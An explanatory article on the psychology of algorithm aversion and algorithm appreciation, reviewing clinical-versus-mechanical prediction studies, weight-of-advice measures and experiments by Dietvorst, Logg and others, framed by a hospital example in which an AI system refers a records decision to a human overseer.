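# Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation: when people discount or over-weight algorithmic advice

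## What are algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, and how are they measured?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm less weight than a human source whose accuracy is equal or lower. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when people believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In this field, "algorithm" means any fixed or computed procedure that turns information into a forecast or recommendation, from a sum done on paper to a large language model. Psychologists have found both tendencies in experiments, and the findings are relevant wherever people make decisions with a machine's recommendations.

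Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to handle requests for patient records. A written rule forbids the system from releasing a patient's record to a third party. A paramedic asks for a record, and the system, based on what it learned from training data, favours releasing it. Because this judgment conflicts with the rule, the system passes the case to a member of staff to decide.

That member of staff is an overseer, a person with authority to make the final decision in a case that an automated system has referred to them. The written instruction is an explicit rule, since anyone can read its conditions and result in advance. The part of the system that favours release is a learned model, whose behaviour can't be read in advance like that. An override is a person's decision to depart from what a rule or model recommends. The overseer can't avoid one here, because releasing the record overrides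 the rule and withholding it overrides the model. The overseer probably also has an intuition about what to do. Experiments on algorithmic advice have mostly dealt with the simpler comparison of one human judgment with one formula, and the field began by asking which of the two is more often right.

### Formulas against experts

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) date the earliest comparison they know of to 1928. For each of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts in the offender's file (age, type of crime, earlier offences and so on) experts regarded as good or bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting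 who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every case.

When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in a 1954 book, there were about 20 such studies. According to Grove and Meehl's later account, the formula equalled or beat the human judge in all of them. (Meehl had originally scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.) The humans often had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview, while the equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors roughly matched the equation for women and did worse for men.

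*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, which is the figure later papers usually cite. Grove and Meehl, in an early account of the same studies, counted a win only when the gap was at least about as large as that between a 60% and a 50% hit rate. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of the studies the clinician had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the clinician, so the comparison, if anything, gave the clinician an advantage.

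Formulas were seldom worse than experts, and often better, at forecasting outcomes for people such as patients, students and parolees. This is a weaker claim than "algorithms beat people", and most of the forecasts used fairly simple statistics. The finding does not establish how well a present-day learned model would judge a request for a medical record, but it explains why psychologists came to treat rejecting a formula as a mistake that needed explaining. Grove and Meehl complained that most professionals still relied on their own judgment. For decades, the evidence that people distrusted formulas consisted largely of such complaints and of stories about experts who would not believe Meehl's results.

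### Two experimental designs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it with paid forecasts. In one of their experiments, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read the details of real past applicants and forecast each one's percentile rank among classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model for the same task from the same kind of data. Before making ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their payment for all ten. Each forecast earned a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the truth. The measure is the share of participants who choose the model. In other versions, the alternative to the model is another participant's forecasts instead of one's own.

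An advantage of this design is that the choice has consequences for participants. However, the choice is all or nothing, so a participant who thinks the model is almost as good as they are gives the same answer as one who thinks it is worthless.

The other common design is the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the participant. The participant makes an estimate, receives advice in the form of another estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from the first. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this design for most of their experiments, handing everybody the same number and changing only the description of where it came from. The outcome is the weight on advice, or WOA:

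WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice (WOA) is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. In one task, Logg and colleagues asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave 163 pounds as the advice. If a participant first guessed 140 pounds and then settled on 150 after seeing the advice, they would have moved 10 of the 23 pounds towards it, so WOA = 10/23 = 0.43. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so this participant would have reduced their error from 24 pounds to 14. Adopting the advice would have reduced it to 1.

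WOA gives more detail than a yes-or-no choice, and it records what people do with advice, which may differ from which adviser they say they prefer. However, some people move away from advice after seeing it, and researchers usually score this as 0, the same score as ignoring it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that this raises the averages. WOA is also unreliable when the advice is very close to the first estimate, because the denominator in the formula is then tiny, and WOA is undefined when the two are equal.

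Averaging WOA across participants can also mislead. If seven participants in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean WOA is 0.3, which could suggest that people typically move about a third of the way toward the advice, although none of them did. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the same warning about mean weights, and *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases.

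The two designs can also give different results for the same person. Someone who trusts their own forecasts slightly more than the model's will choose their own when pay is at stake, and the experimenter will record a rejection of the algorithm. If the same person is given the model's forecast as advice, they may well move 40% of the way towards it. Both results are accurate, but either could be reported as the person's "trust in algorithms".

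The pay-choice design is closer to the hospital overseer's task, because a record either goes out or stays in, with no option in between. Bailey and colleagues likewise caution that all their evidence concerns numerical estimates and leaves out choices between options that differ in kind.

### How much weight does advice deserve?

A WOA of 0.43 is neither high nor low until there is something to compare it with. The usual benchmark is 0.50, and it comes from simple statistics. Take two people who estimate the same quantity. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, their errors are independent, and each has the same error variance, σ². If the judge puts weight w on the other person's estimate and 1 − w on their own, the variance of the combined error is

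((1 − w)² + w²) × σ²

This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals σ²/2. A judge who knows nothing special about the adviser should therefore average the two estimates. Averaging will sometimes make a good first guess worse, but over many estimates it is more accurate than either keeping the first guess or adopting the adviser's.

People move too little towards anyone's advice because they give extra weight to their own first judgment, a pattern that Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Logg and colleagues put the usual movement at 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and estimated 39%, but found signs of publication bias which suggest that the true figure is lower. Participants moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37%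 when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and how individualist the participants' culture was did not predict how far they moved, though the data included few children or older people.

The reasons people discount advice are less settled. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reviews several explanations, which could all be true. One is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from their first estimate. Another is that people know their own reasons for a judgment but not the adviser's, so their own view seems better supported. This explanation would apply fairly strongly to a learned model that gives a number without reasons.

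Not knowing who is more accurate does not seem to fully explain why people underweight advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in how accurate they were, how confident they were, and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. For each trial, the researchers calculated the best possible use of the advice given everything the participant could know at that moment, rather than using a flat 50% as the benchmark. Participants relied more on the better advisers, and the advice generally improved their performance, but they still fell well short of the achievable accuracy, partly because they overweighted their own judgments and their own confidence. This bias persisted in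 a second experiment, in which the researchers told participants how accurate and how well calibrated both they and the adviser were.

People in that study made too little use of a machine's good advice. This could be algorithm aversion, but it could just as well be egocentric discounting, which people also show towards advice from other people. The study can't distinguish between the two because all its advisers were artificial.

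### Averse compared with what?

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from leaving the comparison unstated. A study can compare the weight people give an algorithm with the weight they give another person or their own judgment. It can also compare how people use the algorithm with the most accurate use they could have made of it. Researchers use "aversion" and "appreciation" when discussing all three comparisons, which can lead to different conclusions.

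To isolate the effect of the source being an algorithm, a study must compare the algorithm with another person and make the advice equally good in both conditions. Logg and colleagues ensured this by giving both groups the same number. When the alternative is the participant's own forecast, a single choice cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from a preference for one's own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker, but still present, when participants chose between its forecast and their own.

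Judging whether people give advice the most accurate weight requires a benchmark, and 0.50 may be far too low for an algorithm. In an additional experiment by Logg and colleagues with 671 participants, one group received advice from one person, picked at random from 314 earlier participants, and the other received advice from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. If the errors are independent, averaging 314 estimates divides the error variance by 314, and the best weight on the advice rises from one half to 314/315, or almost 1. Errors that everybody shares limit how much accuracy participants gain by following the average, but they do not change this weight, because the participants' own estimates contain them too. Participants should therefore have replaced their own estimates with the algorithm's.

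| Described source of the advice | Mean WOA | Most accurate WOA | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| An algorithm based on 314 people | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

(The article's discussion at one point prints 0.66 and 0.26 as if they were the weights themselves. They match the shortfalls.)

These participants gave the algorithm more weight than they gave a person, which is algorithm appreciation by the definition above. They also wasted more of the algorithm's advice than of the person's. An article that quoted only one row or one column of the data could therefore present people as either trusting machines or stubbornly resisting them. The imaginary participant's WOA of 0.43 in the photograph example can also be read two ways. It is high for advice from a stranger, but low for an estimate that was only one pound off.

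The term "algorithm aversion" originally had a narrower meaning than it does now. Dietvorst and colleagues used it for the general habit of choosing an inferior human forecaster over a superior algorithm, but they set out to show that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues quote later authors who cite the Dietvorst paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, and they object to that reading. Logg and colleagues' own experiments tested people who had not seen the algorithm perform, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

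Both terms apply whether or not the advice was right in the case at hand. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. In the photograph task, the advice was almost exact, so participants who relied on it more did better, but relying on it more would have hurt them if the advice had been 210. Even if an algorithm is right nine times in ten, a person who always follows it will over-rely on it the tenth time. Automation bias is a related failing that has more to do with attention than with the weight people give advice. People show it when they follow an automated recommendation, or assume all is well because the system raised no alert, without checking enough to catch errors. An overseer who releases every record the system does not flag, without looking at any of them, shows automation bias even in a month when nothing goes wrong.

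### Rules that forecast and rules that bind

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" for any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, explicitly including statistical models and decision rules. Grove and Meehl's "mechanical" methods range from a cut-off on a single score to early pattern recognition by computer. This breadth is harmless when comparing people with formulas, but it hides two differences in the hospital case.

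Explicit rules and learned models both count as algorithms here. Burgess's count of 21 facts was an explicit rule, so a parole board could have read it, checked the arithmetic and seen why a man scored badly. A learned model may predict better but may not allow any of this. Experiments that tell participants only that "an algorithm" or "a statistical model" produced a number cannot show whether people would treat the two differently.

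The other, more important difference is between statistical and normative rules. Burgess's count is a statistical rule for predicting who will succeed on parole. People trust it because it is accurate, so there is no reason to keep it if a better predictor becomes available. "Do not release a patient's record to a third party" is a normative rule. It makes no predictions, so it has no hit rate. Any authority it has may come from the law, the hospital's right to instruct its staff, or what patients were promised when they handed over their information. Someone can consistently believe that such a rule gives a bad result today and that they ought to follow it anyway, which would make no sense for a weather forecast.

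One could object that normative rules ultimately rest on accuracy. Perhaps the hospital adopted its rule because staff who decide case by case release too many records, so the rule compares to their judgment roughly as Burgess's count did to the psychiatrists'. If that is the whole justification, evidence about which policy produces fewer bad releases bears directly on whether to keep the rule. But many people would think that a patient has a claim to confidentiality even where disclosure would do no damage, and data on outcomes can't settle whether they are right. The model's side of the dispute isn't purely a forecast either. Whether the record will help the paramedic treat the patient is a question of fact, but whether that help justifies breaking confidence is not, and there is no measured value, like the 164 pounds, to score the answer against.

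Meehl's and Grove's results therefore apply only partly to the hospital. They give the overseer some reason to take a well-tested model seriously on the factual question, but no reason to prefer the model to the rule, since none of those studies tested a rule of that kind. A wrong forecast is evidence against the formula behind it, though perhaps not very strong evidence. But when the records rule keeps a paramedic from a file that would have helped, the rule may be bad, or it may be a good rule with a drawback that its makers foresaw and accepted.

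## Why do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err?

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their example is a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives at work twenty minutes late. Most drivers would go on trusting their own judgment after this, but many would hesitate to use a satnav again if it had chosen the detour. To test this, the researchers varied what people saw before choosing between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's.

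### What participants saw and what they chose

In the first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played the admissions officer and chose between their own forecasts and the model's for ten paid rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 90. The control group made the choice without any practice. The other three groups first went through 15 real applicants without pay and learned each applicant's true percentile rank. The "human" group made forecasts and saw how far off they were. The "model" group made no forecasts and saw only the model's. The "model-and-human" group made their own forecasts and then saw both sets next to the true ranks.

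Four more experiments varied the design. In one, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Two others took place online and used a different task. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers departed from them in 2011, using five facts such as the state's population rank and its number of major airports. After ten practice rounds, they chose a forecaster for one paid forecast, which earned a dollar if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error. The first airline experiment had 410 participants, and the second, a repeat, had 1,036. In the last experiment, 354 laboratory participants chose between the model and a stranger from the first experiment whose practice rounds they had followed.

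The model was the better forecaster in all five experiments. On the admissions task, its forecasts correlated .53 with the true results, compared with .16 for the participants' forecasts. On the airline task, the correlations were .92 and .69. Participants' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's for admissions and 90 to 97% larger for airlines. But the admissions model still made large errors that people could see. In the first experiment's practice rounds, it missed by 23 percentiles on average, while participants missed by 27.

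Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it in all four experiments that varied this. *Reproducing the original findings*, an independent reanalysis of the larger airline experiment, gives the number of people who made each choice:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
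| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's errors significantly reduced how often people chose it, from 57% among those who had not watched the model to 43% among those who had. Seeing their own errors had no significant effect on that choice.

The choices of people who saw both forecasters are the hardest to explain, because most of them had direct evidence that the model was better. Across the five experiments, 610 of these 741 people saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the drop in choosing the model remained significant in three of the four experiments, but in the smaller airline experiment it could have been chance (p = .11). The share who saw the model do better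 was also lower in the first experiment, which used the admissions task. The sample sizes in the published tests imply that it was only 61 of 90, because 15 noisy forecasts don't always reveal the better forecaster.

The size of the effect also varied. The published tests compare people who saw both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. Converted to a scale from 0 (seeing the model made no difference to the choice) to 1 (it completely determined the choice), the results are 0.38 for the first admissions experiment, 0.23 for the experiment with a stranger's forecasts, and 0.12 and 0.15 for the two airline experiments. People may have tolerated the model's errors more readily where it was very accurate, although the airline experiments also differed in where they took place and how many forecasts were at stake.

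"Abandon" is therefore a strong word for what happened. In the larger airline experiment, seeing the model perform changed the choice of about one person in seven. About 43% of those who saw it err still bet on it, and 43% of those who hadn't seen it perform rejected it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that aversion must have causes other than seeing errors. They tested only two tasks, on participants who weren't professional forecasters, and don't know whether the results would hold for a model many times more accurate than its human rival.

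### Confidence in the model and in oneself

After choosing, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). These are the averages from the first experiment:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
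| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who saw only the model perform rated it 0.55 points lower than the control group did. People who saw only their own errors, which were larger than the model's, rated themselves 0.23 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw both lost much of their confidence in the model but almost none in themselves.

Egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own judgment extra weight, could partly explain why people abandon the algorithm. Seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one experiment, where the human was a stranger. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. But people who had seen the model err were less likely to choose it even when their own forecasts were not at stake.

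Greater confidence in their own forecasts can also make people less likely to choose a model, even when their opinion of the model stays the same. In the experiment that varied the payment rule, some participants earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual five. Compared with the other participants, they were more confident in their own forecasts, about as confident in the model's, and less likely to choose the model.

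The confidence ratings don't fully explain the choices. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the model to fit their decision.

### Expecting perfection

An older explanation, which Dietvorst and colleagues trace to the psychologists Dawes, Einhorn and Highhouse, is that people want perfect forecasts. Someone who expects an algorithm to be perfect will see any error as a sign that it is broken, but people don't expect humans to be perfect.

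Participants' expectations were certainly too high. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right rank, but it placed only 6. They were also unrealistic about themselves, expecting 17 perfect forecasts when they would have made about 2. Among people who considered the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Seeing errors put off even people who still thought the model had the better chance of being perfect, so disappointment that it wasn't perfect can't be the whole explanation.

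People may also hold the algorithm to a fixed standard and default to human judgment when it falls short, even if human judgment is worse. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes an experiment in which participants believed that the algorithm would outperform them but kept to their own forecasts when they also learned that it usually missed their performance goal. This explanation fits the 2015 results quite well, because a model that misses by 23 percentiles looks bad unless it is compared with the participants, who missed by 27.

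People may also take an ordinary error as a sign of worse errors to come. In *To Err is (Not) Human*, Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022) found that consumers expect AI to make fewer errors overall but think it more likely to make a severe one. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen the model perform rated a really bad estimate as somewhat more likely than the control group did (4.4 against 3.8 on a nine-point scale).

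### Preferring a chance of a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argue that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12.

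This makes erratic forecasters attractive. Suppose the displeasure an error causes is the square root of its size. A steady forecaster who always misses by 9 then causes a displeasure of 3. An erratic forecaster who is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 the other half causes an average displeasure of 2.5, the midpoint of 0 and 5. The erratic forecaster feels better, even though the average error is 12.5 instead of 9. With any curve that flattens as errors grow, an erratic forecaster will feel better than a steady one with the same average error.

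In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. Participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as the task became more uncertain, although uncertainty lowers anyone's odds of a perfect forecast. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, people will reject algorithms most often in fields such as medicine and investing, where even the best forecast is often wrong.

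Diminishing sensitivity fits the 2015 airline data less well. Participants in every group thought the model more likely than themselves to forecast a state's rank almost perfectly. Seeing the model perform narrowed this gap only from 1.8 points to about 1.1 on a nine-point scale. If people had chosen only by the odds of a near-perfect answer, most would still have chosen the model. Diminishing sensitivity may matter more in the admissions task, where outcomes were much harder to predict, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask about near-perfect forecasts there. It is also a general taste for variance, so it should make people prefer an erratic human to a steady one.

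### Believing that algorithms do not learn

People may forgive a human error because they expect the person to learn from it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' exploratory ratings, participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, though they thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested whether beliefs about the ability to learn from mistakes affect trust. They told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had been right in 80% of its personality evaluations and wrong in 20%. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62) and thought the psychologist much more capable of learning from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). Statistically, the difference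 in perceived ability to learn accounted for at least part of the difference in trust.

In a further experiment with 400 people, half saw a record that improved over time: 60% correct over the first three months, 70% over the first six months and 80% over the first year. Trust in the algorithm rose from 4.48 to 5.00, matching trust in the psychologist, which did not change. This supports the explanation, but participants may have inferred more than an ability to learn from the improving record. If an algorithm averaged 70% over its first six months and 80% over the whole year, it must have been about 90% accurate in the second half. Participants who noticed this could reasonably trust it more than an algorithm with a flat record of 80%. That can't be the only reason trust rose, however, because the same record did not raise trust in the psychologist.

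Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were right that the model, a fixed formula, would not learn, but they were wrong to expect people to learn much. In the experiment where everybody practised with feedback, participants' average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the 15 practice rounds to 28.6 in the paid rounds that followed, while the model's error stayed at 22.6. At that rate, participants would not have caught up with the model in any reasonable amount of time.

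The overseer of a learned model such as the hospital's may not know whether its developers will retrain it after an error or leave it unchanged for a year, so it is less obvious what people should assume about it. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning algorithm more likely to make near-perfect forecasts in the future than a fixed one with the same record, but that he had not studied the question.

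### Was it reasonable to lose faith in the model?

Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the first experiment, the control group thought the model would land within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. The true rate was about 18%, judging by the average of $1.78 the model would have earned from ten chances at a dollar. Anyone who watched 15 of its forecasts would typically have seen about three hits. People who had watched only the model estimated its hit rate at 28%, and people who had watched both forecasters estimated it at 37%. Both estimates were closer to the true rate than the control group's but still too high, so these people did not overreact in judging the model's hit rate.

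Participants went wrong in comparing the model with themselves. If a model built on the records of hundreds of students misses most of the time, the task is hard, and the participant's own forecasts will probably miss too. People who saw only the model's forecasts barely drew this conclusion. They estimated their own hit rate at 33%, when the true rate was 14%. The control group's estimate was 37%, and the difference between the groups could be chance. On average, people who saw only the model's forecasts therefore came to think they would beat it. People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own still rated the model's hit rate slightly higher, at 37% to 32%, but most of them chose their own forecasts anyway. Expecting too much of the model at first can explain why people's opinion of it fell, but not why they chose themselves while still rating it higher.

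Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants money, because the better forecaster earned more even if both were disappointing. In the first experiment, participants' own forecasts were worth $1.38 on average, 40 cents less than the model's. In the larger airline experiment, their forecasts were worth 30 cents and the model's were worth 49. The choice was most defensible for participants who had done at least as well as the model during practice. They had some evidence for backing themselves, but it came from only 15 cases, and they knew that analysts had built the model from hundreds.

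An overseer could easily end up in the same position as the people who saw only the model. Suppose the hospital sends staff a report each time the AI system wrongly favours releasing a record, but nobody counts the staff's own wrong decisions. The reports are evidence about the system, but staff can't tell from them whether they would have done better on the same requests, and their confidence in their own judgment would stay as high as before.

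The timing of an error also seems to matter. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments comparing a substantial error made when people had just started using an algorithm with one made after long use. The early error caused a large, lasting drop in reliance, while the late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. Rational updating would produce part of this pattern. Suppose a new user starts with as much confidence as if the algorithm had been right nine times out of ten. An immediate error lowers the estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 9/11, or 82%. If the algorithm is right 20 times first, the estimate rises to 29/30, or 97%, and an error then lowers it only to 94%.

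However, if the error comes first and the 20 successes follow, this user also ends at 29/31, or 94%. This simple calculation leaves no lasting penalty for a bad start once the records are equal, so the persistence of the effect is harder to justify. Perhaps people who stop relying on an algorithm also stop noticing when it is right. *When Algorithms Err* also reports that timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions. That would fit with *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), which reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

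### How well the finding holds up

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment as a direct replication because some similar experiments before the first one had given weaker results. With more than twice as many people, the effect was clearly significant. *Reproducing the original findings* obtained the same results from the raw data, which rules out a mistake in the analysis of that experiment but can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

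Later experiments suggest that the reaction depends on the kind of error and the setting. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned how large a forecaster's previous error had been. Aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. In the airline experiments, by contrast, the model lost support even though it made about half as much error as the participants. This may be because a reported figure is easier to compare than a series of forecasts. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman study mistakes that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. As the title indicates, such mistakes put people off human forecasters too.

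In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked whether people judge algorithms harshly because algorithms are usually the newer option. In their first study, 594 people read about a college that tested either its human admissions officer or an admissions algorithm on 100 former applicants. In both versions, the one tested missed 16 of the 30 applicants who had later dropped out. The researchers also varied whether the human or the algorithm was the conventional choice, meaning that the college had used it for ten years, most of the field used it and the system depended on it. Participants then recommended a human or an algorithm for future use.

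When relying on humans was the convention, 55% of participants recommended the human who had made errors, but only 11% recommended an algorithm that had made the same errors. When relying on algorithms was the convention, 18% recommended the human and 19% the algorithm. In a second study, about faulty loudspeakers, the preference reversed when algorithms were the convention, with 31% recommending the erring algorithm and only 7% the erring human.

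Even when the algorithm was the convention, participants in both studies still rated its mistakes as somewhat more serious. The scenarios were hypothetical, the studies were not preregistered, and participants may have taken ten years of service as evidence of reliability as well as custom. However, the change in recommendations was large. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants probably also saw human judgment as the normal way to choose students, so some of their apparent intolerance of algorithms may have been intolerance of the unfamiliar option. In the hospital, the staff and the written rule are likely to be the convention, and the learned model the unfamiliar option.

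### Errors by generative AI

The experiments so far have mostly used forecasting tools, which make familiar kinds of errors. Generative AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". A mistake on an easy task would plausibly damage trust more, because it suggests that the system's other answers are unpredictable.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much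 paid the price and used the tool. Under this procedure, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. In a survey, errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard tasks did, but the average bids, 23 cents for easy-task errors and 25 cents for hard-task errors, did not differ significantly.

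A tool that fails more often is worth less, so lower bids after more errors do not by themselves indicate aversion. Participants actually reacted less than the error rates would justify. If they expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance was worth 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five, yet bids fell by only 6 cents over that range. By this measure, participants bid too little for the best tool and nearly the right amount for the worst. These values are only a rough benchmark, because some participants may have disliked the gamble or doubted that they could write a good prompt. Nobody saw a human make the same errors, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more lenient with a person.

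Anthis and colleagues suggest that it mattered little whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams because both patterns were easy to spot. A user who knows that a tool fails on simple diagrams can plan around it. They propose next testing errors whose pattern is harder to spot. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five errors on hard ones. After the easy-diagram errors, they also bid about 9 cents less than people who follow the subject daily or weekly.

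## When do people give an algorithm more weight than a person?

Dietvorst and colleagues found that many people will bet on an algorithm over themselves if they haven't yet seen it make a mistake. This preference can be much stronger when the alternative is someone else's judgment, and psychologists saw signs of this long before anyone used the term "algorithm appreciation".

### Expert systems in the 1990s

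An expert system is a computer program that gives advice by applying if-then rules, which its makers usually write after questioning specialists. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) found that its 84 participants considered such systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice appeared as if-then rules and supposedly came from an expert system. According to Logg and colleagues, these participants also agreed more with an argument when they thought the computer had made it.

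Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied 71 people who got wrong advice from an expert system. Thirty-six of them agreed with it every time. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and did worse on recall questions. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either examine a message's arguments or go by cues such as who sent it.

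Participants fell into these two groups by agreeing or disagreeing with the advice, so it is unclear whether thinking less about the advice led people to agree with it or finding it convincing gave them less reason to think about it. Logg and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people still prefer a computer after seeing it err, but Dijkstra's abstract reports only that people agreed with wrong advice. Those who barely studied the advice may never have noticed an error.

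### The same number under two labels

In the first of Logg and colleagues' experiments with identical advice, 202 people did the photograph task described earlier. The advice was 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an older study. Half the participants read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and half read that an algorithm had run calculations on past participants' estimates. The mean weight on advice (WOA) was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithm label. At those averages, a person who first guessed 140 pounds would move up by about 7 pounds for the human advice and about 10 for the algorithm's.

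Two further experiments used forecasts. In one, 215 people saw graphs of ten songs' past positions in the *Billboard* Hot 100 and predicted each song's next position. In the other, 286 people read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers. A later experiment repeated the photograph task, mainly with students, and described the human adviser as one other participant.

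| Task | Human source named in the label | WOA, human label | WOA, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | Past participants, averaged | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song ranks | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight from a photograph, repeated | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The gap between the two labels is similar each time, at 0.12 to 0.16, but small compared with the differences between individuals. In the first experiment, the standard deviation within each group was about 0.36, so many people given the human label moved further toward the advice than many given the algorithm label.

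The label affected confidence as well. Participants in the first experiment estimated the chance that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. The average estimate rose from 71% to 80% after advice from the "algorithm" and from 71% to 75% after advice from people. Participants who scored higher on a numeracy test gave somewhat more weight to the algorithm's advice, but they did not give more weight to the human advice. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did.

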